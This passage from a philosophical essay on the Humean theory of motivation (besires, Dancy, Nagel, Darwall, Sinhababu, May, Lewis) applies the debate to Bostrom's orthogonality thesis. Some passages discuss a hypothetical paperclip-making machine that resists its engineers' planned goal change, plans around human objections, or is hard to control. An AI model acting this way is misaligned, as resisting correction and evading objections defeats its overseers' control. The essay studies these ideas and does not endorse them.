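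I think the best Humean reply is to stick with tendencies and accept the broad sense of "desire". Smith's conclusion is then very hard to deny, but much less interesting. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, discusses opponents who suspect Humeans of defending the theory with the broad sense and then drawing conclusions that need the richer one. He tries to avoid this by describing desire more fully. On his account, desires also draw people's attention to what they want and give them pleasure when they become more likely to get it. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie before the grain of the wooden table. This makes the theory substantial enough to be false, so he has to defend it by showing that it explains what people feel and do better than its rivals.

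### Defining desire by reasons

Others keep the idea of good grounds and build it into the definition. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that beliefs are states we have reason to change in light of the world, while desires give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition of a desire, which is roughly that a state is a desire that P if, whenever P is false, being in that state gives a person a "subjective reason to make P the case". A subjective reason is one a person has from her own point of view, even if she is mistaken about the facts. Paar thinks this definition improves on both Smith's and Humberstone's accounts.

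Gregory's account handles the awkward cases better. The gambler's certainty is a belief because he has reason to give it up, whether or not he will. But Sobel and Copp object that this gets the explanation backwards. They think we should be able to say what a desire is before we say which reasons come with it, just as murder is wrong because of other facts about the killing. A defender of Gregory could reply that some things are defined by norms. A debt, for example, is hard to describe without saying that someone ought to pay it.

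Even if the definition is right, it does not help a Humean much. Law imagines someone who gets a vast sum of money for believing that pixies are marching along the wall. If he manages to believe it, he ought to drop the belief because he has no evidence for it, but he also has a very good financial reason to keep it. There is no contradiction, since the two "oughts" are of different kinds. So if directions of fit are just different norms, one state could be subject to both, and a belief could also be a desire. Gregory accepts something like this conclusion in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, where he defends the view that wanting to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it.

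This would also be an awkward definition to use for machines. Kant's followers might say that nothing about paperclips gives anyone a reason to fill the universe with them, even from the paperclip maker's own point of view. If so, Gregory's definition implies that the machine doesn't want paperclips, however many factories it builds. The machine would be just as dangerous. Bostrom is interested in what such a machine would do, so Smith's account in terms of dispositions suits him better.

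### What the argument leaves open

Smith's argument may miss the point even if it works. Philip Pettit's reply from the same year, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), credits Smith with clarifying the debate, but objects that he doesn't bring out "the really central issue" between the two sides and gives no argument that would settle it for the Humeans. That issue is presumably whether a desire has to come from somewhere other than the agent's beliefs, which steps 1 to 4 don't address.

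Smith could fairly answer that he had proved what he set out to prove. In *On Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, a reprint of his 1988 reply to Pettit, Smith (2004) says that the Humean theory is defined by the claim that every motivating reason consists of a desire and a belief. That is the weak Humean theory plus a requirement of belief. If Humeans have only ever wanted the weak theory, the argument is enough. But the weak theory is consistent with the case of the Oxfam donor, whose desire came from her belief.

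In *Reason and Desire*, Smith argues that rationalists, who think that morality is part of what reason requires, should accept his argument. When I believe that p, and that p implies q, I come to believe that q. My first two beliefs explain the third, but it would be odd to call them my *motives* for believing it. A rationalist can likewise say that certain beliefs lead any rational person to a new desire, and that this desire is what motivates them. Smith thinks that Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard were wrong to claim that beliefs can be motives, but that they didn't need the claim, because the real question is whether beliefs can rationally explain desires.

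Smith discusses an example from Nagel in which you realise that your heel is causing the pain in a man's gouty toe, and you want to get off it. He distinguishes two sorts of rationalist. A belief-rationalist thinks that this belief by itself produces the desire in anyone who is reasoning well. A desire-rationalist thinks that you already wanted other people to get what they want, as every fully rational being does, and that the belief only showed you a way to help. A follower of Hume would agree that you had an earlier desire, but would add that a person without it could be just as rational. All three can agree that you lift your foot because you want to. Smith thinks that the way we ordinarily talk about such cases is too unsystematic to show which explanation is right.

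Desire-rationalism is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive the orthogonality thesis from Hume, because it is compatible even with the strong theory. A desire-rationalist can accept that reasoning never produces a new final desire from beliefs alone, and still think that fully rational beings all start with some of the same final desires. So even a proof of the strong theory wouldn't show that a fully *rational* machine could want only paperclips. To answer this, Bostrom would have to rely on his narrow definition of intelligence.

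### Whether it covers machines

Smith's argument has a great advantage over evidence about human beings because it rests on what a goal is. If it works, it covers machines that have goals as well as people.

This account is so broad that it covers almost anything. When a room is cold, a thermostat's setting stays at 20 degrees and the thermostat turns the heating on. Its temperature reading changes when the room's temperature does. Taken literally, Smith's account seems to imply that the thermostat has a desire and a belief, which most people would find hard to accept. A Humean could require more than this before calling something an agent, but the extra requirements would have to be based on something other than direction of fit.

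The line between beliefs and desires can also blur in a machine. The forum post *Direction of Fit* describes a robot that shakes hands. It starts with an expectation about the handshake, and a single parameter controls how far it revises this expectation when it takes someone's hand. If the parameter is high, the robot adapts completely and its handshake is weak, and if it is low, the robot doesn't adapt and its handshake is forceful. The expectation is therefore more like a belief at the high setting and more like a desire at the low one. At a middle setting, the robot would presumably give way a little and push a little. Engineers can build machines without separate stores of beliefs and desires, even if both words apply to what the machines do.

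The argument implies that a paperclip maker with goals is in some state that disposes it to make more paperclips. Bostrom's critics never denied this. As Smith says, even a machine that reasoned its way out of wanting paperclips would always act on a desire, both before and after it changed its mind.

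## Mental states said to be belief and desire at once

Smith's argument about direction of fit did not rule out besires, single states that would be both belief and desire. J. E. J. Altham coined the word in 1986. People who believe in besires usually have moral judgements in mind. They think that when a woman judges that she ought to comfort a friend, her judgement can be true or false like any belief, and it also motivates her to act without a separate desire.

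Bromwich's point that the belief and the desire would have different contents applies here too. In an example from *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment* (Park 2013), a person believes that saving a drowning child is moral and wants to act as if that is true, so she jumps in, or condemns a strong swimmer who only watches. *Virtue as knowledge* (Little 1997) describes besires in the same way.

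If moral judgements are besires, the weak Humean theory survives, because a besire moves people and so counts as a desire in the broad sense. The strong theory is harder to defend, because anyone who reasoned from ordinary beliefs to a moral judgement would also have reasoned her way to a new final desire.

### McDowell's virtuous person

The best-known account of such a state is older than the word "besire". McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes a kind person as someone who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, which he considers a capacity for perception. When she sees that a friend needs comforting, that is her whole reason for comforting him. If she needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, her action wouldn't be kind. McDowell concludes that what she sees fully explains what she does.

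A Humean could object that a less kind person might see the same thing and stay at the party, so the kind person must have something extra, a desire. McDowell replies, following Aristotle, that the less kind person doesn't see quite the same thing. The less kind person knows that his friend is upset, but his wish to stay clouds his appreciation of it.

Once McDowell's kind person sees her friend's trouble properly, the fun of the party no longer strikes her as a reason to stay, so she doesn't weigh one against the other. McDowell says that her reason for going "silences" the others. A guest who still feels the pull of the party and drags himself away has self-control, which McDowell distinguishes from virtue. In a note he draws the strong conclusion that truly seeing the situation would *necessitate* acting. A distracting desire interferes by stopping the person from seeing the situation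 that way, not by blocking the effect of seeing it.

A Humean would split the kind person's state into a belief that her friend is in trouble and a concern for her friends. McDowell grants, for the sake of argument, that these two explain why she leaves the party. But they would equally explain why someone left while thinking that, on this occasion, he ought to stay. They don't explain why the friend's trouble stood out for her among all the other things she knew and cared about. McDowell explains that by her whole conception of how to live. He thinks nobody could write this conception down as a set of rules, because any rules would sometimes give answers that their own author thought wrong. We can understand it only by coming to see particular situations as she does. So, on his view, there is no desire that can be separated from her way of seeing.

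Sinhababu, in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, replies that hunger is a very good comparison, because virtuous people's desires make moral reasons stand out to them as hunger makes food stand out. This reply seems strong, since a state can be hard to put into rules and still be a desire. A person's taste in music guides what she listens for, and she might be unable to describe it except by playing records. McDowell agrees that a conception of how to live is a desire-like state, but he denies that anyone could identify it separately from what the virtuous person sees.

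According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Little hold that only a particular type of moral belief necessarily motivates, one that belongs to a complete conception of the situation and a wider understanding of how to live. A man who agrees in passing that he ought to visit his aunt, and then forgets, is therefore not a counterexample, because his belief is not of this type.

### Dancy's pure theory

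Jonathan Dancy agrees with Humeans that two mental states are needed to move someone to act, but he thinks both are beliefs. *Three Accounts of Cognitivist Internalism Undermined* (Skelton 1997) illustrates the theory Dancy published in 1993 with a man whose girlfriend is in extreme pain. The man believes that she is in pain and that a dose of morphine would relieve it. Dancy holds that the gap between how things are and how they would be if she had the morphine moves the man to act. The man does want to give it to her, but this desire is just his being moved by the gap, and it does not help cause the action. Dancy calls this the pure theory. He rejects besires as well as the Humean theory, since no state in his account is both a belief and a desire.

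In later work Dancy gave an argument for the theory, which Tanyi (2013), in *Pure Cognitivism and Beyond*, reconstructs in some detail. In outline:

1. What motivates a person is different from the person's being motivated, just as an explanation is different from what it explains.
2. Nobody has a desire without being motivated.
3. So having a desire is the same thing as being motivated.
4. So what motivates people is never a desire, and must be a belief.

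Tanyi rejects step 2 because of cases like Harry's. Harry wants Paula to fall in love with him without his doing anything to bring it about. He can't act on this desire without defeating it, so he has the desire but no motivation. Tanyi also thinks that step 3 wouldn't follow from step 2. If every desire came with motivation, that might be because desires *produce* motivation, as Humeans say.

The pure theory also needs to explain why some gaps move people and others don't. A cruel man could hold both beliefs about the morphine and leave it in the drawer. The kind man knows he could pour the morphine down the sink, but the gap between a full bottle and an empty one doesn't move him. Dancy could add that the kind man sees his girlfriend's pain as a reason to help her. But then the explanation depends on whether someone could see it as a reason and still not be moved.

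Dancy regarded the pure theory as a step towards a more radical one, on which the situation moves us, rather than our own states of mind, so that the man is moved by the girlfriend's pain itself.

### The argument from depression

The main objection to all these views is that people sometimes keep a moral judgement and lose the will to act on it. The philosopher Michael Stocker wrote in 1979 that exhausted or despairing people can see all the good they might do and lack the will to do it. Alfred Mele imagined a woman named Eve, who falls into a severe depression after unexpectedly losing her husband and children. She still thinks that she ought to look after her sick uncle, as she did before, but she no longer has any motivation to do it. Smith used cases like these against besires. Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, supplies a premise that Smith took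 for granted, and with it the argument runs:

1. Before her loss, Eve judged that she ought to help her uncle, and she was motivated to help him.
2. Now she makes the same judgement and has no motivation to help him.
3. If a person can be in a state without being motivated, that state is never the ultimate source of the motivation.
4. So Eve's judgement never moved her. Some separate state did, presumably a desire that she has now lost.

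McDowell would have to reject step 2 and say that Eve no longer sees her uncle's illness as she once did. Bromwich defends a reply of this kind. She says we observe only that depressed people *claim* to believe that they ought to do things, not that they still fully believe and understand this. She cites studies in which depressed people have irrational thoughts and an unduly bleak view of themselves and their future. This evidence lends the reply some support but doesn't establish it, because Eve could think that she is worthless and her future is hopeless while still seeing perfectly clearly what she owes her uncle.

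Park asks what Eve has, if it isn't a moral belief. She thinks it is one, and she can explain why her uncle needs her. If the only sign that her view has clouded over is that she stays in bed, McDowell's claim can't be tested. He could give a stronger reply by pointing to other signs, perhaps that Eve no longer notices when her uncle hasn't eaten. But some depressed people presumably do notice, and feel guilty about it. McDowell said he meant this part of his case only to show that people shouldn't dismiss out of hand the idea that virtue is knowledge.

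Dancy rejects step 3. He thinks a state can move people in its own right on some occasions and fail to on others, provided something explains the failure, such as despair, drink or clinical depression. This is a reasonable view of causes in general. When a struck match lights a stove, the fact that wet matches don't light is no reason to think something else lit it.

Skelton objects that Humeans can say the same about desires. A man with agoraphobia sees his child drowning in the garden pool and desperately wants to save him, but can't leave the house. His desire is still the kind of state that moves people, and his illness explains why it didn't move him. Skelton concludes that Dancy gives us no reason to abandon Hume's account. The example also gives Humeans a reason to abandon step 3, because the man's desire fails the same test as Eve's judgement.

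Swartzer develops this problem with real cases. Caitlin Davies, describing her depression on television, said that "it doesn't matter how much you want to do something, you just can't". Russell Goddard had electroshock therapy so that he could go to his son's wedding, but on the day he couldn't get out of bed. It broke his heart, which suggests that he still wanted to go. If step 3 is true, his desire to be there could never be what moves him either.

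A Humean could say that Goddard must have had some slight motivation to go, too weak to notice, but then Eve might have some slight motivation to help her uncle. The Humean could say instead that Goddard was stopped by his certainty that he would fail, but Eve might be certain that she would fail too. Swartzer concludes that the argument from depression counts against Humeans as much as their opponents. He seems to be right that it can't show where motivation comes from. But if Eve's case is possible, a person can make a moral judgement without being motivated, and that matters more for Bostrom.

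### Other attempts to pull them apart

Park has a different argument for treating belief and desire as separate. Suppose you are thirsty, believe there is water in the refrigerator, and want to open the refrigerator. Then you notice a bottle of water on the table and drink it. You still believe there is water in the refrigerator, but you no longer want to open it. Park infers that belief and desire depend on different physical conditions and so can't be one state. The example works for water, but someone who believes in besires can say that only moral judgements are besires, and that a reason to save a drowning child doesn't depend on being thirsty.

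Nick Zangwill compares two people who are equally sure that it is wrong to take bribes. Neither is depressed or confused, yet one refuses a bribe and the other takes it. Zangwill thinks the best explanation is that one has a stronger desire to do right. Park suggests a reply for defenders of besires, who could say that besires vary in both confidence and strength, and that the two people have equally confident besires of unequal strength. Varying in both ways need not make a besire a separate belief and desire, since a single sound can vary independently in pitch and loudness.

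Besires might also exist outside morality. *A State of Besire* (2021) offers hope as an example. When Brown's boss tells him he won't get a raise, Brown stops believing he will get one, but he may go on hoping until he sees his next pay cheque. His hope outlasts strong evidence, as a desire would, and then gives way to conclusive evidence, as a belief would. Hope also isn't just a belief plus a desire, since two people can want to win the lottery and think it equally unlikely, while only one of them hopes to win. A Humean could answer that the hopeful one just thinks about winning more. Even if hope is a besire, that wouldn't be much of a problem for a strong Humean, because people hope for things they already want.

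### What the view would have to say about machines

Even if McDowell is right about kind people, other intelligent agents need not have besires. An engineer might build a machine that stores its knowledge separately from its goal. The machine could know that people ought not to be turned into paperclips. A besire theorist can deny that this is a real moral judgement, because it doesn't move the machine to act. But the machine could still use this knowledge to predict what people will object to and to plan around their objections, and Bostrom counts that as intelligence.

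McDowell's account of how people become virtuous also gives reason to doubt that intelligence alone would make a machine virtuous. He uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding 2, reaches 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is going on as before. McDowell thinks the rest of us continue in the same way because we share a human nature and ways of responding, and that moral teaching relies on the same background. A mind without it might never learn to see what a kind person sees. He also denies that anyone could prove from the outside that virtue is rational. In a note, he allows that someone can appreciate what a way of thinking is like from the inside without sharing it, if their own is similar enough. A machine that understood kindness in this way could predict everything a kind person would do without being motivated to do the same.

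Only a much stronger claim would threaten the orthogonality thesis: that no agent of any kind can grasp the moral facts without being moved by them. This is the second step of the motivating-belief objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, J. L. Mackie, who thought there were no moral facts, read Plato as holding something like this, that anyone who knew the Form of the Good, the eternal standard of goodness, would pursue it whatever else they wanted. Eve looks like a counterexample to the claim. A defender could limit it to agents in good working order, which would exclude Eve but not a healthy paperclip maker. The defender would then have to explain why the paperclip maker isn't in good working order without simply counting its indifference to morality as a fault.

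The motivation would also have to be strong, because a confident but weakly motivating besire wouldn't stop the paperclip maker. McDowell's version avoids this problem because the virtuous person's reasons silence all competing considerations, but Dancy's does not, since the beliefs it describes can fail to move people at all.

Bostrom's critic also still needs the first step of the objection, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would grasp the moral facts. A superintelligence probably would grasp them if that means being able to state them, defend them and predict what follows from them, but it is hard to see why this ability must move it. If grasping them instead means seeing the world as McDowell's kind person does, it would certainly be moved, but it is hard to see why a superintelligence must see the world that way. The critic needs one sense of "grasp" in which a superintelligence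 must both grasp the moral facts and be moved by them. McDowell's sense doesn't meet the first requirement, because on his account seeing what kindness requires takes a certain upbringing as well as intelligence.

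## Whether a belief can produce a new desire

Most of Hume's modern opponents accept that beliefs and desires are separate states and that nobody acts without a desire. But they think a person can reason from beliefs alone to wanting something new for its own sake. If they are right, the strong Humean theory is false, and an agent could gain a new final goal by learning something and thinking it through.

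### Nagel's argument from prudence

Thomas Nagel argued for this view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), using the way people plan ahead. Suppose you don't want any milk tonight, but you know that you will want some in the morning and won't feel like going out for it. So you go to the shop now. Applied to this case, his argument runs:

1. You don't now want milk. You only believe that you will want it tomorrow.
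2. That belief makes it reasonable to go to the shop tonight, and it is enough to explain why you go.
3. So although you do want to go to the shop, you want to because of the belief. The desire is a product of your reasons and not their starting point.

A Humean will say that you already had a standing desire that your future wants be met, and that buying milk is a means to that. Nagel thinks this makes prudence optional. A thirty-year-old who does not care what happens to him after sixty lacks the standing desire, so on the Humean view he has no reason to save. Nagel thinks he does have a reason, because he is the same person at both ages.

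This may be right about what the man has reason to do, but the strong theory is about what could move him. Smith gives a similar reply, that your belief about tomorrow gives you a normative reason, not a motivating one. Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, finds this puzzling, because Smith takes normative reasons to be facts about what would be desirable, and your belief about tomorrow could be false. He also suspects that if Smith refuses to count the trip as intentional unless a desire caused it, the Humean theory amounts only to the claim that "reasons that involve desires involve desires".

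The milk example doesn't settle the question, because nearly everyone has a standing concern for their own future. To refute the strong theory, Nagel would need an example of someone who has no such concern and plans for tomorrow purely because he believes he will have desires then.

### Roberta and the film

Stephen Darwall gave a fuller example in *Impartial Reason* (1983). Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town and knows only vaguely of poverty and suffering elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States who suffer from brown lung, earn low wages and have employers who break the law to keep unions out. Shocked and dismayed, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall says her vivid awareness of the workers' suffering could move her without any earlier desire. In the version May uses, the film also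 leads her to believe that she has a moral obligation to help, and she acts because of that belief.

Darwall gives two reasons for doubting that Roberta already wanted to relieve suffering. She didn't see the workers' plight as a chance to do something she had been wanting to do. And people who want something tend to think about it and look for ways to get it, which she had never done.

Sinhababu replies that she had wanted something slightly different, that other people not suffer. Someone with this desire is upset to discover suffering, and is content if somebody else relieves it. She hadn't thought about it much because nothing in her town brought it to mind. He compares his own strong desire that his mother not come to harm, which he seldom thinks about because she is healthy and lives somewhere safe.

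His positive evidence is Roberta's shock. On his account, a desire moves people to act, directs their attention, and causes displeasure when they learn that the world is further from what they want than they had thought. Vivid sights and images strengthen all these effects. A sheltered person with an aversion to suffering would therefore feel just the shock that Darwall describes on seeing a film that showed a great deal of it.

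The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Sinhababu's *Humean Nature* (2017) finds this convincing and adds a case about money. Carrie, who is carefree, reads a powerful account of what happens to people who don't save for retirement. To her friends' surprise, she becomes anxious and starts saving. She would hardly have felt anxious if she had never cared about her future finances.

I doubt the shock proves this much. It suggests that Roberta minded other people's suffering by the time she felt the shock, but she might have started to mind during the film. May (2019) argues in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* that moral emotions are often consequences of moral beliefs. For example, people sympathise with a student who missed classes because of a car accident, but not much with one who left town with friends. So Roberta may have been dismayed because she had concluded that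 the employers were wronging the workers. A Humean can answer that this conclusion would upset only someone who already minded people being wronged.

Sinhababu also imagines a man called Pinkerton, who sees the same film and understands the facts as well as Roberta does. Because he dislikes working-class people and is a little sadistic, he looks for a summer job as an anti-union thug. The example is a good reply to Darwall, since it shows that the facts in the film don't move everyone in the same direction. But it doesn't answer May, because Pinkerton presumably doesn't believe that he ought to help the workers.

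### The two parts of Sinhababu's theory

In his 2009 paper, Sinhababu defends two claims. The first is that action always requires a desire and never requires any mental state besides a desire and a belief about means. The second is the strong theory, which he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!" Darwall can accept the first claim but not the second.

*Humean Nature* makes the claim about reasoning stricter. In Sinhababu's summary, reasoning creates a desire only by combining a desire for an end with the belief that something would make that end more likely, and removes a desire only by breaking up such a combination. For instance, a woman who learns that a tablet won't help her headache stops wanting the tablet. Her wish for relief doesn't depend on any such combination, so she can't reason her way out of it. If this were true of all minds, a paperclip maker could never reason itself out of its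 final goal.

### Scanlon and desires that follow judgements

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argues more generally that judgements can produce attitudes. He calls an attitude "judgement-sensitive" if an ideally rational person would form it when she judged there was enough reason for it, and lose it when she judged there wasn't. Belief and fear are judgement-sensitive, but hunger isn't, since a person may be just as hungry after deciding she has no reason to eat.

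Many desires seem to depend on beliefs, as fear does, rather than arising without them, as hunger can. Suppose a woman wants to go to a former colleague's funeral because she thinks she owes it to him. If she found out that he had stolen from her, she might decide that she owed him nothing and stop wanting to go. Scanlon thinks that people in such cases are moved by seeing something as a reason, and that desire adds no further motivation. But the example doesn't refute the strong theory, because the woman may have had a standing desire to do what she owes people, and only changed her mind about whether she owed him this.

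Scanlon also points out that people often do things they have "no desire to do", such as giving a friend bad news. Sinhababu replies that in ordinary speech "desire" usually means only what he calls positive desire, which brings delight when we expect to satisfy it and disappointment when we don't. He also counts aversions as desires, and these bring relief and anxiety instead. The person with bad news dreads his friend's unhappiness but is even more averse to leaving the friend uninformed.

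Sinhababu explains the feeling of obligation in the same way. A teacher who has promised to return papers tomorrow turns down a party and says he is doing what he *has* to do, not what he wants to do. The thought of breaking the promise makes him anxious, as an aversion to breaking it would. Hume's opponents already need aversions to explain other actions, such as why a man surrounded by bees gets up and moves.

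A harder example for Sinhababu is Scanlon's head of a philosophy department, who sets his own interests aside as irrelevant when he makes a decision, rather than weighing them against the department's. A Humean seems to have to describe this as one desire outweighing another. Sinhababu suggests that the man is strongly averse to letting his own interests decide and knows it, so acting on them doesn't seem to him to be an available option, and people don't weigh options they think are unavailable. This explains why he doesn't weigh his interests. It is less clear whether it also captures his sense that they are *irrelevant*, but he might have that thought without being moved by it.

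### May on the burden of proof

May gives the most exact statement of what the two sides disagree about. A "rationalizing" explanation shows what a person saw in favour of an action. In Nagel's terms, which May borrows, a desire is motivated if it has a place in an explanation of this kind, and a sudden yen to touch someone's elbow is unmotivated. The two sides disagree about final desires, which May calls "ultimate":

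- Humeans hold that all final desires are unmotivated.
- Rationalists hold that some final desires are motivated.

If Roberta's belief that she ought to help gave her a final desire to help, and made sense of it, the rationalists are right on this point. Humeans can allow that a moving experience or even a blow to the head caused her final desires, but not that she reasoned her way to them.

May argues that the burden of proof is on Humeans, because people constantly explain actions by citing only moral beliefs. When Charlie Crist, then governor of Florida, proposed pardoning the singer Jim Morrison in 2010, he said he was doing it simply because he thought it was the right thing to do. May counted over 35 million web results for phrases such as "because she thought it was the right thing to do", compared with 4.5 million for phrases such as "because he wanted to do the right thing". He thinks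 we should take such talk literally unless there is a good reason not to, just as most people put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that all motives are selfish.

This argument seems weak to me. People also say "I took an umbrella because I thought it would rain", and nobody concludes that they didn't want to stay dry. We leave out desires that listeners can take for granted, and a wish to do the right thing could easily be one of them. *Humean replies to Regard for Reason* (2019) likewise argues that such everyday explanations are compatible with the Humean theory.

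Sinhababu accepts that he has to show his theory explains things better, and his main argument is simplicity. Everyone agrees that hunger, thirst and lust move people through desire. If desire can also explain Roberta and the teacher, there is no need for a further process in which beliefs create desires by themselves. May has three answers:

- Simplicity is a poor guide in psychology, where theories have tended to gain parts. Psychologists used to speak of memory, for example, and now distinguish short-term, long-term, procedural, episodic and other kinds.
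- It isn't clear that the Humean theory is simpler. Humeans already accept that people move from a belief to a desire when an earlier desire is present, and rationalists only add that the earlier desire is sometimes absent.
- Simplicity only breaks ties, and May doesn't think there is a tie.

The answer about memory is the best of these. On the second point, *Humean replies to Regard for Reason* defends distinguishing processes by what they connect. A step from a belief alone to a desire would then be a new kind of process. That seems right, but adding one kind of process is a small drawback if there is any independent evidence for it.

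### Whether reasoning has to start from a desire

Humeans could avoid the argument about simplicity by showing that reasoning about what to do must start from a desire. Simon Blackburn adapts a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but asks why it must accept the conclusion, and keeps asking however many premises Achilles adds. Blackburn's tortoise can believe that it would prefer lettuce, that now is the time to choose, and even that it is right to prefer lettuce, and still not choose lettuce. Adding beliefs never seems to produce a choice, which may suggest that a desire is missing.

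May replies that if every new desire had to come from an earlier one, there would have to be an endless series of desires. Humeans must therefore let some desires arise without earlier ones, and he sees no principled reason why a belief couldn't produce one. But Humeans seem to have a reason, since they say that the first desires, like hunger, aren't products of reasoning, just as people don't infer what they see from anything else.

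May's better point comes from Nagel. Carroll's story shows that an ordinary inference doesn't require a further belief that it is a good one, because at some point a thinker just has to draw the conclusion. Perhaps someone who believes that she ought to help can likewise come to want to help without first wanting to do whatever she ought. She would need only a disposition to go from the belief to the desire. May says that this disposition isn't itself a desire, because it has no content and so gives her no goal.

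Gibbons argues that this step is also reasonable. Taking an umbrella because you believe it's raining makes sense if you accept the rule "If it's raining, take an umbrella", and whether you should accept that rule depends on what you want. The corresponding rule here is "If you ought to do something, do it". Gibbons thinks this rule is at least as acceptable as the tautology "If you ought to do something, you ought to do it", so whether you should accept it doesn't depend on what you want.

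But a man who thinks he ought to visit his aunt, and stays at home, can accept the tautology. He lacks the willingness to do what he thinks he ought to do, and a Humean will call this willingness a desire. If Gibbons says that every rational person has it, his position is close to that of Smith's desire-rationalist, whose view is compatible with the strong theory.

### Wanting to do whatever is right

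If Humeans say that Roberta already wanted to do whatever was right, Smith has a different objection. Suppose a friend reads Peter Singer, becomes a utilitarian, and starts giving as much help to strangers as to his family. Later he changes his mind and concentrates on his family again. His motivation follows his moral beliefs each time. Smith thinks that if the beliefs don't produce the new desires themselves, only a desire to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, could explain this. The friend would then want to help his family only as a means to doing right. But good people care about their families, and about justice, for their own sake. Smith calls wanting only to do what one believes is right "a fetish or moral vice".

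The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to Smith. David Copp points out that a person can want to do what is right and also care directly about the people she loves. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir thinks that a good person's desire to be moral helps turn her judgement into a wish to help, which may later continue without that desire. Copp also suggests that people could be disposed to want whatever they judge to be right, immediately and without any general desire to do right. This last reply answers Smith, but a strong Humean can't use it, because May attributes the same disposition to Roberta.

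Smith's objection is also about whether a motive is admirable, and people may be less admirable than he thinks. Sinhababu doesn't need a desire to do right to explain most cases. He thinks that an emotional disposition, such as horror at suffering, usually leads both to the judgement that something is wrong and to the motivation to stop it. He uses the desire to do right only for cases where someone adopts a moral belief because of an argument or what others tell them. The friend who read Singer may be such a case, so he is a better test of the strong theory than Roberta.

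### Whether any case could decide it

Examples may never refute the Humeans, because they can always propose an earlier desire. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau describes a woman who wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer and goes to law school. She finds the work dull, spends a summer as a carpenter, loves it, and drops out. He thinks her false belief led her to enroll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that she may have wanted to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law was like, or may have wanted to please her parents.

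If "desire" means any state that moves people, such replies are always available and uninformative. But Sinhababu's desires have other effects, so when he says that someone has a desire, he has to expect those effects too. If Roberta had always been averse to suffering, she should have winced when other children got hurt. Suppose someone had never minded other people's pain, or the thought of doing wrong, and began to want to help the poor only after a dry argument convinced her that she ought to. She would be a human version of one of Sinhababu's Angels, and he would have to count her as evidence against his theory.

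May discusses James Lenman, a Humean who accepts that a belief could cause a new desire without help from an earlier one, but denies that the belief could ever rationally explain the desire. Lenman compares such a case to someone who learns that there is no parsley on the moon and therefore wants to put some there. May replies that believing an act to be right, unlike believing that the moon lacks parsley, shows what the person saw in the act. This seems right. But observing Roberta could not settle the disagreement, because Lenman and May could agree on everything that happened in her mind and still disagree about whether to call it reasoning.

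### What rationalism implies for other agents

May, a rationalist, grants that some people go from judging an act right to wanting to do it while others don't, and he explains the difference by saying that some people are better constituted than others. So the belief produces the desire only in an agent with the right disposition, and nothing he says rules out an agent that has the belief but lacks the disposition. Rationalists such as Korsgaard and Smith can add that a *rational* agent would have the disposition, which would make the paperclip maker irrational but still possible.

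An agent with the disposition would be hard to control because its final goals would depend on its moral conclusions. Chalmers expected machines to be hard to control if Kant was right. The agent's moral conclusions could also be wrong. If someone persuaded it of a false moral theory, it would come to want what the theory recommended, just as the friend changed his behavior toward his family twice after reading Singer.

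Suppose a machine that wants to make paperclips learns that tomorrow its engineers will make it want staples instead. Bostrom expects the machine to resist the change, since it would then make fewer paperclips. But if Nagel is right that believing you will want something tomorrow gives any rational agent a reason to prepare for it today, the machine ought to start setting aside wire for staples. Most people would buy the milk in Nagel's case, but they would presumably be less willing to prepare for a future desire that they now thought was terrible. This suggests that we prepare for our future desires partly because we already approve of them, and a Humean can easily explain that approval as a present desire.

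## Lewis's proof against treating desires as beliefs

Cases like Roberta's are hard to settle because a Humean can always suppose that she had an earlier desire. The philosopher David Lewis tried to settle part of the dispute with mathematics. In *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988), he used decision theory, which describes how a rational agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together. He argued that a rational agent's desire for something can't simply be its belief that the thing would be good. If the proof works, it applies to any agent that reasons by the rules of probability, including a machine.

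### Voting for Meane

Lewis begins with a department that has to hire either Neiss or Meane. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Hume's opponents say that your belief moved you against your desires. Lewis answers that desires can be warm, like your wish to have Neiss as a colleague, or cold, like your desire to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires move people too.

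An opponent could accept this and say that the cold desire just *is* your belief that hiring Meane would be good, or that a rational person can't have one without the other. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) quotes Lewis as treating these two claims as equivalent, so the proof is also an argument against besires.

Lewis then states the claim precisely. According to the Desire-as-Belief thesis, for any statement A, such as "Meane gets the job", there is another statement, "A is good", and a rational agent always desires A exactly as much as it believes that A is good.

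### Credence and value

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). When an agent learns something, it should set its credence in the possibilities this rules out to 0 and scale up its credences in the rest in proportion. Philosophers call this rule conditionalization. For example, if you learn that a fair die has landed on an even number, your credence that it landed on six should rise from 1/6 to 1/3.

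Lewis measures how much an agent desires A by its expected value. This is the average value of the different ways A might come true, where the likelier ways count for more. Suppose you value a sunny holiday at 0.8 and a wet one at 0.4, and you think that if you go there is a 3/4 chance of sun. The holiday's expected value is then 3/4 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.7. In symbols:

V(A) = Σ C(w | A) × u(w)

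Here w stands for each complete way the world might be, C(w | A) is the agent's credence in w given that A is true, and u(w) is how much the agent values w.

If you learn that you are going on holiday, the holiday's expected value stays at 0.7, because you had already calculated it on the assumption that you would go. Lewis's proof depends on the value staying the same.

### The proof

Lewis gave a complicated proof in 1988 and a simpler one in a 1996 sequel. The simpler one runs:

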